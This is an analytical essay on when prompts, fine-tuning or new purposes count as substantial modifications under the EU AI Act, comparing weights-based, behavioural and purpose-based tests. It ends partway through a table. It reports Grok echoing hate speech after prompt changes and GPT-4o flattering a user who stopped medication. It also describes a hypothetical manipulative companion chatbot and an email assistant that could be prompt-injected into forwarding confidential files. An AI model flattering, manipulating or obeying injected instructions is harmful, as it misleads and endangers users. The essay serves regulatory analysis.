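For most chatbots, the label "adaptive" makes no difference to whether the Act applies, because the European Commission treats adaptiveness as an optional feature of AI systems. The label could affect which high-risk systems "continue to learn". Recital 128, which Pacchiardi and colleagues quote, describes these systems as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". That phrase doesn't require new weights, so a hiring tool with a memory could arguably count as one.

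### How Sun and colleagues draw the boundary

Sun and colleagues reach nearly the same division by a more explicit route. They begin with a 2024 description by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation whose definition of an AI system closely resembles the EU's. From it they derive three tests for whether something belongs to a model:

- it is a core component that the system needs in order to produce outputs
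- it consists of parameters that change while the developer builds the model
- those parameters usually stay fixed after release.

They then simplify these to two conditions. The item must be a component of the system, and it must consist of trained parameters. They also include the model's architecture, because weights cannot produce an answer without it.

A user's prompt meets neither condition. Neither do the intermediate numbers a model calculates while answering, which disappear afterwards. A company's searchable collection of documents can be part of the system, but it is data, not trained parameters. A content filter may contain trained parameters, so Sun and colleagues leave its status open. They count a LoRA adapter as part of the original model, not a second model, because it works with the frozen weights to produce a single answer and nobody uses it alone.

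They apply the same reasoning to data. Training data falls within the scope of the model because it shapes the parameters, while data the software retrieves during use belongs to the wider system. The 500 decisions would therefore concern the model in version B and only the system in version A.

The requirement for trained parameters is almost the only part of the definition that excludes a stored system prompt. Like an adapter, a stored prompt stays fixed after release, works with the weights to produce a single answer, and has little use without them, but it is not produced by training. The requirement makes the definition clear, but the definition cannot serve as independent evidence for the weights view because it assumes what supporters of that view need to show.

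Sun and colleagues discuss a 2025 proposal by Hacker and Holweg, who class system prompts and minor fine-tuning as insubstantial modifications, and heavier fine-tuning and jailbreaking as substantial ones. Jailbreaking means getting a model past its safety limits, which people can often do with a prompt alone. Sun and colleagues object that such schemes try to measure a modification without first specifying what is being modified. They are right that the law needs a definition of a model, but it does not follow that the definition has to exclude prompts.

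Sun and colleagues' better argument is the practical one that the line between models and systems is useful if it follows the division of work between companies, so that each company is responsible for what it controls. The line follows that division fairly well in the hiring example, since the developer controls the original weights and the firm controls the system prompt. Sun and colleagues accept that the definition should be changed or dropped if it stops matching real differences in control.

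This view already fits commercial products poorly, because developers often sell a "model" together with their own safety filters and system prompt. OpenAI began calling its public documentation a "system card" instead of a "model card" with GPT-4, and Anthropic did the same with Claude 3.7. Customers who use such a product over the internet usually cannot inspect the weights, so the ease of auditing them helps only the developer and anyone the developer gives access to.

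An auditor can also learn less from a file of weights than its exactness suggests. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to declare the accuracy to expect from them. When a provider keeps retraining a system, *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) interprets this accuracy as a property of the training recipe, because one checkpoint (a saved set of weights) does not describe the next version. Prompts create a similar difficulty without retraining, because testing a checkpoint with one system prompt may not show how it behaves with another.

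Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, argues that a system remains the same over time, regardless of its parts, if it has the same function, has to meet the same requirements for working properly, and meets them to the same degree. On this account, the firm could replace the model in version A and still have the same hiring tool. It could also end up with a different tool by keeping the model and changing the 500 examples, if the rankings became less accurate or less fair. Ferrario is writing about systems, so this does not refute the weights view, but it does show that proving the weights are unchanged leaves open whether the system is the same.

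### Does it matter how long a prompt lasts?

A system prompt can outlast an adapter, which undermines a common defence of the weights view, that prompts disappear while training leaves a permanent mark. A recruiter's question does disappear, but a product that handles 100,000 conversations a day may keep the same system prompt for six months, and that prompt then shapes about 18 million conversations. An adapter may last only an afternoon. A test based on lasting effect would therefore count the system prompt as a modification but not the adapter.

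A more careful version of the defence is that fine-tuning changes the model itself, so other companies can receive the change without knowing it. Suppose the hiring firm merged version B's adapter into the weights and passed the result to another employer. The second employer would receive any bias against older applicants but could not read the 500 decisions that caused it. With version A, the firm could pass on the original model without any bias caused by the examples in the prompt. If it passed on the prompt too, the second employer could at least read those examples.

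This is a good reason to regulate changes to weights that companies pass on, since much of model providers' documentation is meant for businesses that build on their models. It is a weaker reason to distinguish between versions A and B when both stay in the same firm. It also does not help a rejected applicant, who can see neither the system prompt nor the weights.

Defenders of the weights view can accept all this and say that a lasting prompt is part of the system, and that the law can hold somebody responsible for that system without deciding that the model has changed. A case from Shanghai shows how this can work. In September 2025 a court there convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a companion app, of producing obscene materials for profit. The app used another company's language model, and the developers argued that this model was inherently able to generate sexual content.

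According to Sun and colleagues, the court looked instead at how the developers had built the app, including their changes to the system prompt and safety settings. It treated these as evidence that the developers had deliberately encouraged explicit conversations, and did not need to find that they had modified the model. The South China Morning Post reported in January 2026 that the developers were appealing. The case was not about the AI Act, but their defence resembles the argument that a prompt only brings out what a model can already do. Even if that argument is right, it does not excuse the person who wrote the prompt.

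### What the reply leaves uncovered

Under the AI Act, the reply works best for high-risk systems, because the rules on substantial modification can apply to a new system prompt whether or not the prompt modifies the model. Those rules do not cover other systems. Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Act Update*, a law-firm summary, that most of the Act's obligations apply to high-risk systems.

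Suppose a company builds a companion chatbot for adults on somebody else's model. It puts 400 sample conversations in the system prompt, in which the chatbot flatters users and talks them out of logging off. The product would probably not be high-risk, because the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include companionship as such. The company would not have to run a risk-management system or carry out a conformity assessment. It could replace the examples with more manipulative ones the following month without assessing the product again.

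Some rules would still apply. The Act's transparency duties, in force since 2 August 2026 according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, include telling people that they are dealing with an AI system. The Act also bans certain manipulative techniques that cause significant harm. Consumer and data protection law still apply. If the underlying model poses systemic risk, its developer has to assess and reduce that risk, and Sun and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice for model providers includes filters and staged access as possible measures. But systemic risk concerns large-scale harm, and the developer may never see how one customer's chatbot treats lonely people. A good deal of chatbot behaviour is neither addressed by telling users that the chatbot is artificial nor covered by the ban on serious manipulation, and nobody has to test for it in advance.

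Counting prompts as modifications of the model would do little to close this gap. If the company had fine-tuned the model on the same 400 conversations, it would still be far below the one-third threshold and would have no duties as a model provider. Even if the Commission abolished the threshold and treated both methods as modifications, the company would ordinarily need only documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of any training data. With a systemic-risk model, it would also have to evaluate the model, but for large-scale dangers. To make the company test how its chatbot affects users, the EU would need to impose a duty tied to the system, for example by adding companion chatbots to the high-risk list. It could do that without deciding whether a prompt modifies a model.

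## The view that a change in behaviour should decide

People who think behaviour should decide argue that if two changes have the same effect on what a model does, the law should attach the same consequences to both, whether the company retrained the model or changed its prompt. They reason that an applicant whom the model pushes down a shortlist has the same grievance in either case.

The AI Act's stated aims include protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, and a model's weights can harm these only through the outputs they help to produce. A rule based on behaviour would also not count quantisation as a modification when it barely changes a model's answers.

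Some product law already works this way. The test in Article 3(23) of the AI Act is what a change does to a high-risk system, whatever the technique. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, describe a similar rule in the EU's General Product Safety Regulation. Under that rule, a change is substantial if it was not foreseen in the original risk assessment, creates a different hazard or a higher risk, and was made by someone other than the end user.

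To apply the same idea to general-purpose models, a regulator would need to measure how much a model's behaviour has changed. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose two ways to do this, one based on the model's abilities and the other on its individual answers.

### Measuring a change in abilities

A capability profile is a short list of scores, here one for each of four cognitive domains. Evaluators rate how demanding each test question is, then measure how the model's success rate falls as the questions get harder. A model that can answer harder questions gets a higher score.

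Call the original model's scores O₁ to O₄ and the new version's N₁ to N₄. Pacchiardi and colleagues discuss two distances between the profiles:

L1 = |O₁ − N₁| + |O₂ − N₂| + |O₃ − N₃| + |O₄ − N₄|

L∞ = the largest of those four differences

Suppose the original scores (4, 5, 3, 4) and the new version scores (4, 5, 4, 4.5). The differences are 0, 0, 1 and 0.5, so L1 is 1.5 and L∞ is 1.

Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer L1 because it counts every change and because successive changes in the same direction add up. If the company first raised the third score by 1 and later raised the fourth by 0.5, the two L1 distances would sum to 1.5, which equals the L1 distance from start to finish. The two L∞ distances would also sum to 1.5, but the L∞ distance from start to finish would be only 1.

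Neither distance shows whether the model has improved or got worse. A version that scored (4, 5, 2, 3.5) would be worse than the original, yet exactly as far from it as the improved version is. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that removing skills from a model is much easier than adding them. A regulator worried about dangerous new abilities would have to look at the sign of each difference as well as its size.

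### Measuring a change in answers

For individual answers, Pacchiardi and colleagues turn to a measure called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed it to study whether AI models give higher marks to models that resemble them. The formula is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

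Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at the chance level, and a negative value means agreement below that level.

The simplest version of CAPA uses only each model's chosen answer. Take ten equally hard questions with four options each. The original model gets questions 1 and 2 wrong. With a new prompt it gets questions 2 and 3 wrong, and its wrong answer to question 2 is a different one. The two versions agree on seven questions, so observed agreement is 0.7. Each is right 80% of the time, and there are three wrong options per question, so

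chance agreement = 0.8 × 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.2) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.653

That makes κ about 0.13. The two versions agreed on 70% of the questions, only slightly more than the 65% expected from two unrelated models that were right this often. If both versions had given the same wrong answer to question 2, κ would be 0.42.

The full version uses the probability a model gives to each option, so it can detect when a model becomes more or less sure of the same answer. But it can give a low score to two identical models, which makes it awkward for detecting modifications. If a model gives 60% to the right answer on every two-option question, its observed agreement with an exact copy of itself is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Its chance agreement is also 0.52, so κ is 0, the score for two unrelated models. A regulator would first have to score the original model against itself and then see how much lower the altered version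 scored.

CAPA also needs questions with right answers, because it uses accuracy to estimate how much agreement to expect by chance. There is no answer key for ranking job applicants. An evaluator could still count how often two versions of the hiring tool agree, but could not correct that count for chance.

### Why the two measures can disagree

In the ten-question example, both versions got eight questions right at the same level of difficulty. Their capability scores would be identical, even though κ is only 0.13.

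Conversely, κ can stay high when a model's ability rises. Suppose a test has 100 four-option questions, ten at each of ten levels of difficulty. The original model answers everything up to level 5 correctly, the altered one answers everything up to level 6 correctly, and both give the same wrong answers above level 6. They agree on 90 questions and κ is about 0.84, which looks like a minor change even though the altered model's ability has gone up by a whole level.

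Pacchiardi and colleagues favour capability profiles, partly because the law defines general-purpose models by the wide range of tasks they can perform. Profiles also depend less on the choice of test questions, and earlier research found that they help predict performance on unfamiliar tasks. A regulator could reuse the results, since the same researchers have proposed these tests for deciding whether a model is general-purpose. They acknowledge that the choice is a matter of values. A profile suits a regulator who cares about broad changes, but it will not detect changes limited to a few specific tasks.

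The hiring tool, however, involves only a few specific tasks. Five hundred hiring decisions, whether included in a prompt or used to train an adapter, would probably have little effect on the model's scores in four broad domains, even if they taught it to rank older applicants last. The preferred measure might well treat versions A and B alike, as supporters of the behavioural view want, but only because it would find little change in either. Comparing the model's answers on matched CVs would be far more likely to reveal this bias.

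### Measuring a prompted model

Neither calculation uses the weights. Goel and colleagues note that measures based on answers work even for models that outsiders can reach only over the internet. An evaluator could put the firm's 500 decisions in front of every test question and calculate a profile or a κ in the usual way. So Pacchiardi and colleagues leave prompts off their list of modifications by definition, not because a prompt's effect can't be measured.

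Three of the study's four authors later co-wrote *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), which measures the propensities of prompted models, meaning what they tend to do as opposed to what they can do. One of its examples is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average, at $15. A model with too little caution picks the $500 gamble and one with too much takes the $10, and both are worse choices.

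Ordinary capability tests assume that more is always better. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues instead give each question a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and model the chance of a good answer as

P = k × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the model's propensity, σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, a sets how sharply the chance falls near the limits, and k scales the peak to 1. For the money question, the limits are −3 and 1 on a scale of risk aversion. Software can find the value of θ that best fits a model's answers to about 250 such questions.

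The experiment covered twelve models and four propensities, using seven system prompts that ranged from strongly encouraging a tendency to strongly encouraging its opposite. In 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity, the correlation between the prompt's intended strength and the measured result was at least 0.9. For introversion, only four models reached that level, and one barely responded, with a correlation of 0.12. The experiment shows that evaluators can measure the effect of a system prompt, but it does not show what 500 examples would do, because these prompts told the models outright which tendency to display.

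That matters because a model's propensities can change while its abilities stay the same. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after it became excessively flattering. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, from the non-profit The Future Society, reports that when one user said they had stopped taking their medication and had a spiritual awakening, the chatbot replied that it was proud of them. A test of reasoning or knowledge could easily miss a change like that. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognised this gap and suggested adding propensities to the profile, but left that for future work.

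The tools for doing so are still rough. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found that information about propensities improved predictions of whether a model would answer correctly, but only by about 0.02 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A follow-up by Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, extends the method to 28 propensities, including conformity, altruism and need for power. One AI model wrote the questions with a target range for each, and another judged the range without seeing the target. The judged range matched the target exactly on 30.5% of questions and came within one level at both ends on 83.2%. None of the 28 propensities is a bias against people of a certain age or sex, so an evaluator of the hiring tool would have to build a test for such bias separately.

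### A test that combines compute with risk

Hacker, a law professor, and Holweg, a professor of operations management at Oxford, offer a compromise between measuring behaviour and counting computation. They call it compute and consequence scanning. A company that modifies a general-purpose model would become a model provider if either

- it used more than a third of the original training compute, or
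- a structured review showed that the modification created major risks.

Meeting one condition would be enough, unless the company produced extensive evidence to the contrary. The review borrows from failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method in which a team lists the ways a product could fail and ranks them by severity, likelihood and how hard they are to detect. A significant change in any risk the Act covers would bring the ordinary duties of a model provider, and only a change in systemic risk would add the stricter ones.

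Hacker and Holweg add the second condition because they consider computation an unreliable guide to behaviour. Even a little fine-tuning can make a model misbehave in areas unrelated to the new training data. They also point out that a compute threshold cannot apply to system prompts. They treat a new system prompt as an insubstantial modification by default, but make an exception if it creates or increases a major risk, such as by telling the model to produce hate speech or deceive people.

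In principle, then, a prompt could make its author the provider of a modified model, but Hacker and Holweg still treat prompts and documents more leniently than training. In one of their examples, a company fine-tunes a model on news reports and the model then falsely accuses someone of a crime. They count this as a substantial modification. They do not count a maintenance assistant that looks up outdated manuals, even though workers could be hurt or killed as a result. They reason that the fault lies in the choice of documents and that ordinary liability law already gives the company a reason to choose well. But liability law can also deal with false accusations, and if risk were the test, the possible deaths should weigh at least as heavily.

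The hiring tool would probably get the same uneven treatment. Hacker and Holweg write that someone who customises a chatbot to evaluate CVs would likely become the provider of a high-risk system but not of a model. But they would count fine-tuning on skewed demographic data as a substantial modification where it could lead to discrimination. On that reasoning, version B might modify the model and version A might not, even if both disadvantaged the same applicants. A company that deliberately wrote a prompt to discriminate could still fall under their exception.

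A useful suggestion for the behavioural view is that the original developer keep a copy of the unmodified model, so that an investigator can run the same tests on both versions. If only the modified version produces the harmful output, the modification is the likely cause. The comparison works equally well for a prompt and an adapter.

### What new instructions did to Grok

In 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI showed the public unusually clearly what a changed prompt can do. xAI makes the Grok models and runs a Grok chatbot that replies to posts on the social network X.

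On 14 May xAI's chatbot Grok began answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning, telling it to give a specific response on a political topic (Gizmodo, *Elon Musk's xAI says unauthorized modification made Grok spout white genocide*). The company had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February (The Decoder, *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses*, 2025). After the May incident, it promised to publish Grok's system prompts so that the public could review every change (IT-Online).

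The events of July are harder to attribute to one change because xAI made several within a week. PolitiFact reported that over the weekend of 4 July xAI added instructions to assume that media viewpoints are biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Then, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, a software update accidentally restored old instructions. The update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). During that time Grok praised Hitler and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hate online, according to AFP's report in ARY News, *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* (2025).

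xAI said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", a statement that appears in Wccftech's *Grok meltdown xAI apologizes after 16 hour rampage echoing extremist posts*. To find it, the company ran ablations, which means removing parts of the instructions to see what difference each part makes. The software developer Willison (2025) quoted the company's account of what it found. xAI blamed three passages. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend politically correct people, another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Together, xAI found, they led Grok to set aside its core values for the sake of an engaging reply and to echo hate speech already present in a thread.

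xAI ran these tests itself, and it had an interest in blaming a few lines it could delete. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) shows that in its first public response, on 8 July, the company mentioned updating the model as well as blocking hate speech before Grok could post it. PolitiFact attributed Grok's repeated problems to its training material as well as its instructions. That is plausible even if xAI's account is accurate, because a differently trained model might only have been rude when given the same three passages.

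Some of Grok's odd behaviour that month did not come from an instruction. When users asked Grok 4, a new model, for its surname, it searched the web and found a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". xAI acknowledged in a later statement, which Willison also quoted, that when users asked the model for its opinion, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said. The system prompt did not tell it to consult Musk, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*. xAI still responded by editing the prompt, so a prompt can also change behaviour that it did not cause.

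Outsiders often cannot tell which kind of change a company has made. When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered misinformation and disinformation. WUSF (2025) reported that Musk promised to fix this by the morning, and that the answer then became low fertility rates. Users could not tell from the two answers alone whether xAI had altered the weights or a line of text.

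New York Times reporters put 41 political questions to Grok through xAI's programming interface, using the system prompts that xAI had used at different dates, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. If the model behind the interface stayed the same, any consistent difference in the answers had to come from the prompts. By 11 July, the answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, mainly on government and the economy, while about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, according to a passage in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). These movements would partly cancel out in a single left-to-right average, but a measure that adds up the size of every change, as L1 does, would count them all.

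The July incident also supports the behavioural view because a consequence scan that relied on reading the prompt could have missed the combination. A reviewer who only read the three passages might have worried about the line on political correctness, but an instruction to sound human and engaging looks harmless. xAI identified the combination by running the chatbot with and without each part.

But a behavioural test could easily have missed the change in Grok's behaviour. Part of the problem was that Grok copied the tone of the thread it was replying to, and a set of standalone questions, such as an exam or the 41 political questions, contains no hateful thread to copy. An evaluator would have had to think beforehand of testing Grok's replies to hateful threads.

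### How much change, and compared with what?

Pacchiardi and colleagues set no threshold for either of their measures. They say that setting one is a policy decision and would need data they did not have, and no regulator appears to have set one since. The one-third threshold is also a policy choice, so this is not a decisive objection. The greater difference is in the work required. A firm can estimate its training compute from its records in a few minutes, whereas a capability profile requires extensive testing, which would be a heavy burden for a small personnel department.

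Pacchiardi and colleagues hope to find shortcuts that reduce the testing needed. Researchers would apply one technique at several strengths to several models, for example by storing the weights with 8, 6 and 4 bits of precision, and measure how much each model's profile changed. If strength predicted the change in profile well enough, a regulator could set a limit on strength and skip most of the testing. Researchers could try the same with prompts containing 10, 50 and 500 examples. I expect disappointing results, however, because 500 fair hiring decisions and 500 biased ones could affect a model's behaviour very differently even though the prompts are the same length.

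The same difficulty affects fine-tuning. Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that anyone will soon be able to predict the limits of a behavioural change from the amount of fine-tuning alone.

A low threshold would also cover many routine updates. The Future Society analysed 143 changelogs that five leading developers published between October 2023 and January 2025, and judged that 61.1% of the updates could increase systemic risk. Its criteria were broad enough to include launching an app on a new type of phone. If every such update required a full assessment, developers would spend much of their time assessing changes that turned out to be harmless.

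A model can answer like a cautious accountant under one prompt and like a pirate under another, so it has no single behaviour to measure. Supporters of the behavioural view can address this by separating the standing text s, which the company supplies, from the text x, which the user types. They would run the product on the same set of user messages x before and after the company's change, and compare the answers. A new system prompt or adapter could then count as a modification, but a user's question could not.

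Evaluators still have to choose a baseline for measuring the change. All three versions of the hiring tool behave very differently from the bare model, which does not rank job applicants without instructions, so even version C, with its one short instruction, would count as a major modification. If evaluators compare A and B with C instead, they can isolate what the 500 past decisions added, including any bias against older applicants. But C is the right baseline only because the tool is meant to rank job applicants, and evaluators cannot learn that purpose from the model's behaviour.

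## The view that purpose and new risk should decide

On the third view, the law should start with what a company wants a model to do. A company should take on a provider's duties if it gives a model a use that can seriously harm people, or exposes them to a risk nobody has assessed, whichever technique it used. Versions A, B and C of the hiring tool would fall under the same rules, because all three rank people for jobs.

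### Why the technique might not matter

Suppose a manager gives a chatbot short descriptions of ten colleagues and asks it to rank them by reliability. A bad ranking loses the manager a prize at most if they are picking a team for the office quiz, but it can put somebody out of work if they are deciding whom to make redundant. The weights, prompt and answer can be identical in both cases, so an auditor comparing the weights or an evaluator comparing the answers would find no difference.

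The view also depends on what earlier testing covered. A vendor that tests a CV-ranking tool on applications for shop work learns how the tool treats those applicants, but little about how it would treat surgeons. A hospital that uses the tool to shortlist surgeons has gone beyond the vendor's evidence, even if it doesn't change the software.

Judging by purpose is also practical, because the hiring firm knows that its tool is for ranking applicants and can say so without estimating FLOPs or running a capability test. The firm chose that use, and the developer of the underlying model may know nothing about it.

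### A prompt template and a retailer's hiring tool

Schnurr's paper for CERRE applies this reasoning to prompts. In the earlier recruiting example, the customer does little technical work beyond writing a prompt template, and Schnurr specifies that the legal trigger is the new purpose, not a technical change. The template matters mainly as evidence of that purpose. A template of the same length for ranking holiday destinations would not make anyone the provider of a high-risk system.

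In another of Schnurr's cases, a retailer buys a high-risk tool that the vendor has assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer then uses it to evaluate existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that judges candidates from video recordings. Schnurr considers these changes likely to be a substantial modification if the vendor's assessment did not anticipate them.

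Four smaller changes to the same tool are harder to classify:

- the retailer uses it for every job it advertises, without changing anything else
- the HR department retrains it periodically on the latest twelve months of applications
- the HR department uses the vendor's settings to change how much each selection criterion counts, and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist
- the vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version.

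The first change would not count as a modification under either of the earlier views, since the weights stay the same and the tool would give the same answer to the same application. The third is the closest to editing a prompt, because it changes who gets shortlisted without changing any code or training data. Schnurr does not give a firm answer for any of the four. The answer depends largely on how broadly the vendor defined its original assessment, which Schnurr describes as a strategic choice.

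To make such cases more predictable, Schnurr proposes that the Commission's guidelines list changes that may alter a high-risk system's risks. Changes to the model include fine-tuning, while changes to the system include new tools, new data sources and "revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities". Other groups cover safety filters and human oversight. A listed change would be substantial only if it affected compliance, for instance by adding a risky function or significantly altering the system's accuracy, bias or robustness.

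The entry on prompts is too narrow for this view. Version C of the hiring tool can already rank applicants, so adding 500 past decisions to its prompt may not unlock any new capability, but it could introduce a bias against older people. Schnurr's separate criterion on bias would cover that change better.

Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the supporters of the series. CERRE also discussed each draft in closed meetings with companies, regulators, EU institutions and civil society groups, though the paper states that they bear no responsibility for its contents. Some of its recommendations would suit large technology companies, particularly the one that routine updates should normally stay outside the rules on substantial modification. The conclusion about the recruiting tool would also suit Microsoft, which supplies general-purpose systems, because it puts the main duties on the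 customer instead of the supplier. But that conclusion follows fairly directly from the wording of Article 25(1)(c), so there is little reason to distrust it.

### How vendors describe their products

If purpose decides, a lot depends on who defines it. The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, published on 19 May 2026, give considerable weight to the vendor's own documents. Under the draft, a general-purpose system counts as intended for high-risk uses if its documents present it as broadly applicable and do not consistently limit it or exclude those uses, particularly when such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

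The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as effectively presuming that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes. It points out that many vendors explicitly mention recruitment, legal research or public-sector decisions in their marketing.

The draft could change who is responsible for the hiring tool. A vendor that advertises its assistant for every office task, including recruitment, may already be the provider of a high-risk system, so a firm that adds a ranking prompt could remain a deployer. In Schnurr's recruiting example, the general-purpose system is not high-risk at the start. The same ranking prompt could therefore make a firm a provider or leave it a deployer, depending only on how the vendor advertises its assistant.

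Vendors therefore have a strong reason to exclude hiring as a use in all their documents. A customer that uses the assistant for hiring anyway becomes the provider, and may get little help with its new duties. As Schnurr explains, the original provider has no duty to cooperate under Article 25(2) if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. A small firm could then have to assess a system it knows only from public documentation. This is a serious weakness of the purpose view, because the company that chooses the purpose often lacks the information to assess the risk.

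These rules could still change. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), a law-firm summary, gives 23 July 2026 as the deadline for comments. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a software vendor's guide, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year. The Commission does not appear to have published them by early December.

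### How product law identifies a new risk

The idea of a substantial modification is older than AI regulation. Suppose a manufacturer assesses the risks of using a bench saw to cut wood, and a workshop then fits a faster motor and a blade for cutting steel and sells the saw. The original assessment barely covers the danger of flying metal fragments, so it makes sense to treat the workshop as the maker of a new product. It would not make sense if the workshop had only repainted the saw.

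The Commission's Blue Guide, a non-binding handbook on EU product rules, sets out this approach for products in general. Schnurr reduces it to a rule of thumb that a change is substantial if it takes a product outside its original risk assessment, either creates a new hazard or raises the risk, and requires new protective measures. Other laws have adapted the idea.

| | When a change is substantial | Main consequence |
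|---|---|---|
| Blue Guide (2022) | It alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the initial risk assessment did not foresee, and it changes the nature of the hazard or raises the risk | The product counts as new when someone supplies it or puts it into service |
| Cyber Resilience Act | It affects compliance with the EU's cybersecurity requirements, or alters the purpose for which the manufacturer assessed the product | Someone who makes the change and supplies the product takes on a manufacturer's duties |
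| Colorado's AI Act (2024 text) | It is deliberate and creates a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination | Whoever makes the change becomes a developer |
| Product Liability Directive | Product-safety law treats it as substantial or, where that law has no threshold, it meets a test much like the Blue Guide's | Someone who makes the change outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies the product or puts it into service, is liable as a manufacturer |

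All four tests could cover a prompt because none depends on retraining, but they differ in how much they require beyond the change itself. Under the Blue Guide, a new purpose counts only if the hazard also changes or the risk rises. Under Article 3(23) of the AI Act, a new purpose that the assessment did not foresee is enough on its own. If a retailer edited the prompt of an applicant-ranking tool so that it ranked staff for promotion instead, the AI Act's test could apply even if the new use were safer.

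The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers software and connected devices, defines substantial modification in almost the same two-part way as the AI Act. According to Schnurr, the Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act tells companies to ask whether an update opens new ways to attack the product, or changes how likely or how serious a known risk is. The Commission published the final guidance on 27 July 2026. It is non-binding, covers the meaning of substantial modification, and includes 67 practical examples on the Act as a whole, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. The Act's main obligations apply from 11 December 2027.

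Prompts can easily create the kind of risk this guidance is about. Suppose a company sells an email assistant and adds one sentence to its system prompt, telling it to carry out any request in an incoming message. An outsider can now email the assistant and ask it to forward confidential files. The assistant might perform as before on a test of its writing or reasoning, but the company has created a new way to attack it.

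Colorado's test is narrower because it concerns only discrimination, but it fits the hiring example well. Adding 500 past decisions to a prompt is a deliberate change, and so is training an adapter on them. In both cases, a firm can reasonably foresee that the decisions may be biased. The law also exempted changes that a system made by continuing to learn, if the deployer had determined them in advance in its impact assessment and the technical documentation included them.

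The technique still mattered elsewhere in the law. Employers with fewer than 50 full-time staff did not have to carry out impact assessments if they met several conditions, including not using their own data to train the system. A small firm could arguably have met that condition with version A but not with version B, although both use the same 500 decisions.

In 2025 Colorado's legislature postponed the start of the Act from February to 30 June 2026, while lawmakers and companies argued over how to rewrite it. So the 2024 text is more useful as an example of how to draft such a test than as a guide to the law companies in Colorado must currently follow.

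Colorado's wording also raises a problem for the whole view, because "new" could mean only a kind of risk that was absent before. A hiring tool built on a language model already carries some risk of age discrimination before anyone adds past decisions, so on that reading, making the discrimination much worse might not count. The Blue Guide avoids this problem by including increases in risk, but almost any edit to a prompt could slightly raise some risk. A regulator that followed the Blue Guide would have to say how large an increase matters, just as it would under the behavioural view. Starting with purpose at least helps the regulator identify which risks to measure.

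The EU's new Product Liability Directive deals with compensation and expressly treats software as a product. It covers products supplied or put into service after 9 December 2026. It would be of little use to a rejected job applicant, because discrimination alone is not grounds for a claim. It fits the companion chatbot discussed earlier better, because it covers death, physical injury and medically recognised damage to psychological health.

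If that chatbot's maker replaced its sample conversations with more manipulative ones that made a user ill, the maker could not escape liability simply by showing that the original version was safe. The directive makes manufacturers responsible for defects caused by software updates under their control. A court would probably treat a new system prompt as such an update, though the directive does not mention prompts. The user would still have to show that the product was defective and caused the illness, and nobody would have had to test the new conversations beforehand.

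### Planning changes in advance

A company that had to repeat a full assessment after every edit might stop improving its product. American medical-device law addresses this problem with predetermined change control plans, which Congress expressly authorised in December 2022. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices two years later.

Take a manufacturer whose software looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. It expects to retrain the software later so that it works with new scanners. Under the FDA's approach, the process runs as follows:

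1. The manufacturer describes each planned change specifically. "Retrain on scans from two further scanner models" could qualify, but "improve the software" is too vague.
2. It writes a protocol for making each change, covering how it will collect data, how it will retrain the model, which tests the new version must pass, and how it will release the update and inform users.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each change separately, how the changes could affect one another, and what would happen if it made all of them.
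4. It submits the plan with its application to sell the device, and the FDA reviews the two together.
5. Once it has authorisation, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application each time, as long as it follows the protocol and records the results.
6. If a version fails its tests, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan. A change outside the plan goes through the ordinary rules, which may require a new application.

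The plan must generally keep the device within its intended use. A manufacturer could not use one to turn stroke software into a tool for diagnosing tumours.

The AI Act already allows something similar, because a change that the provider foresaw or planned in the initial conformity assessment is not a substantial modification. For version A of the hiring tool, the firm's plan might look like this:

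| Change to the prompt | Limits | What the firm does before release |
|---|---|---|
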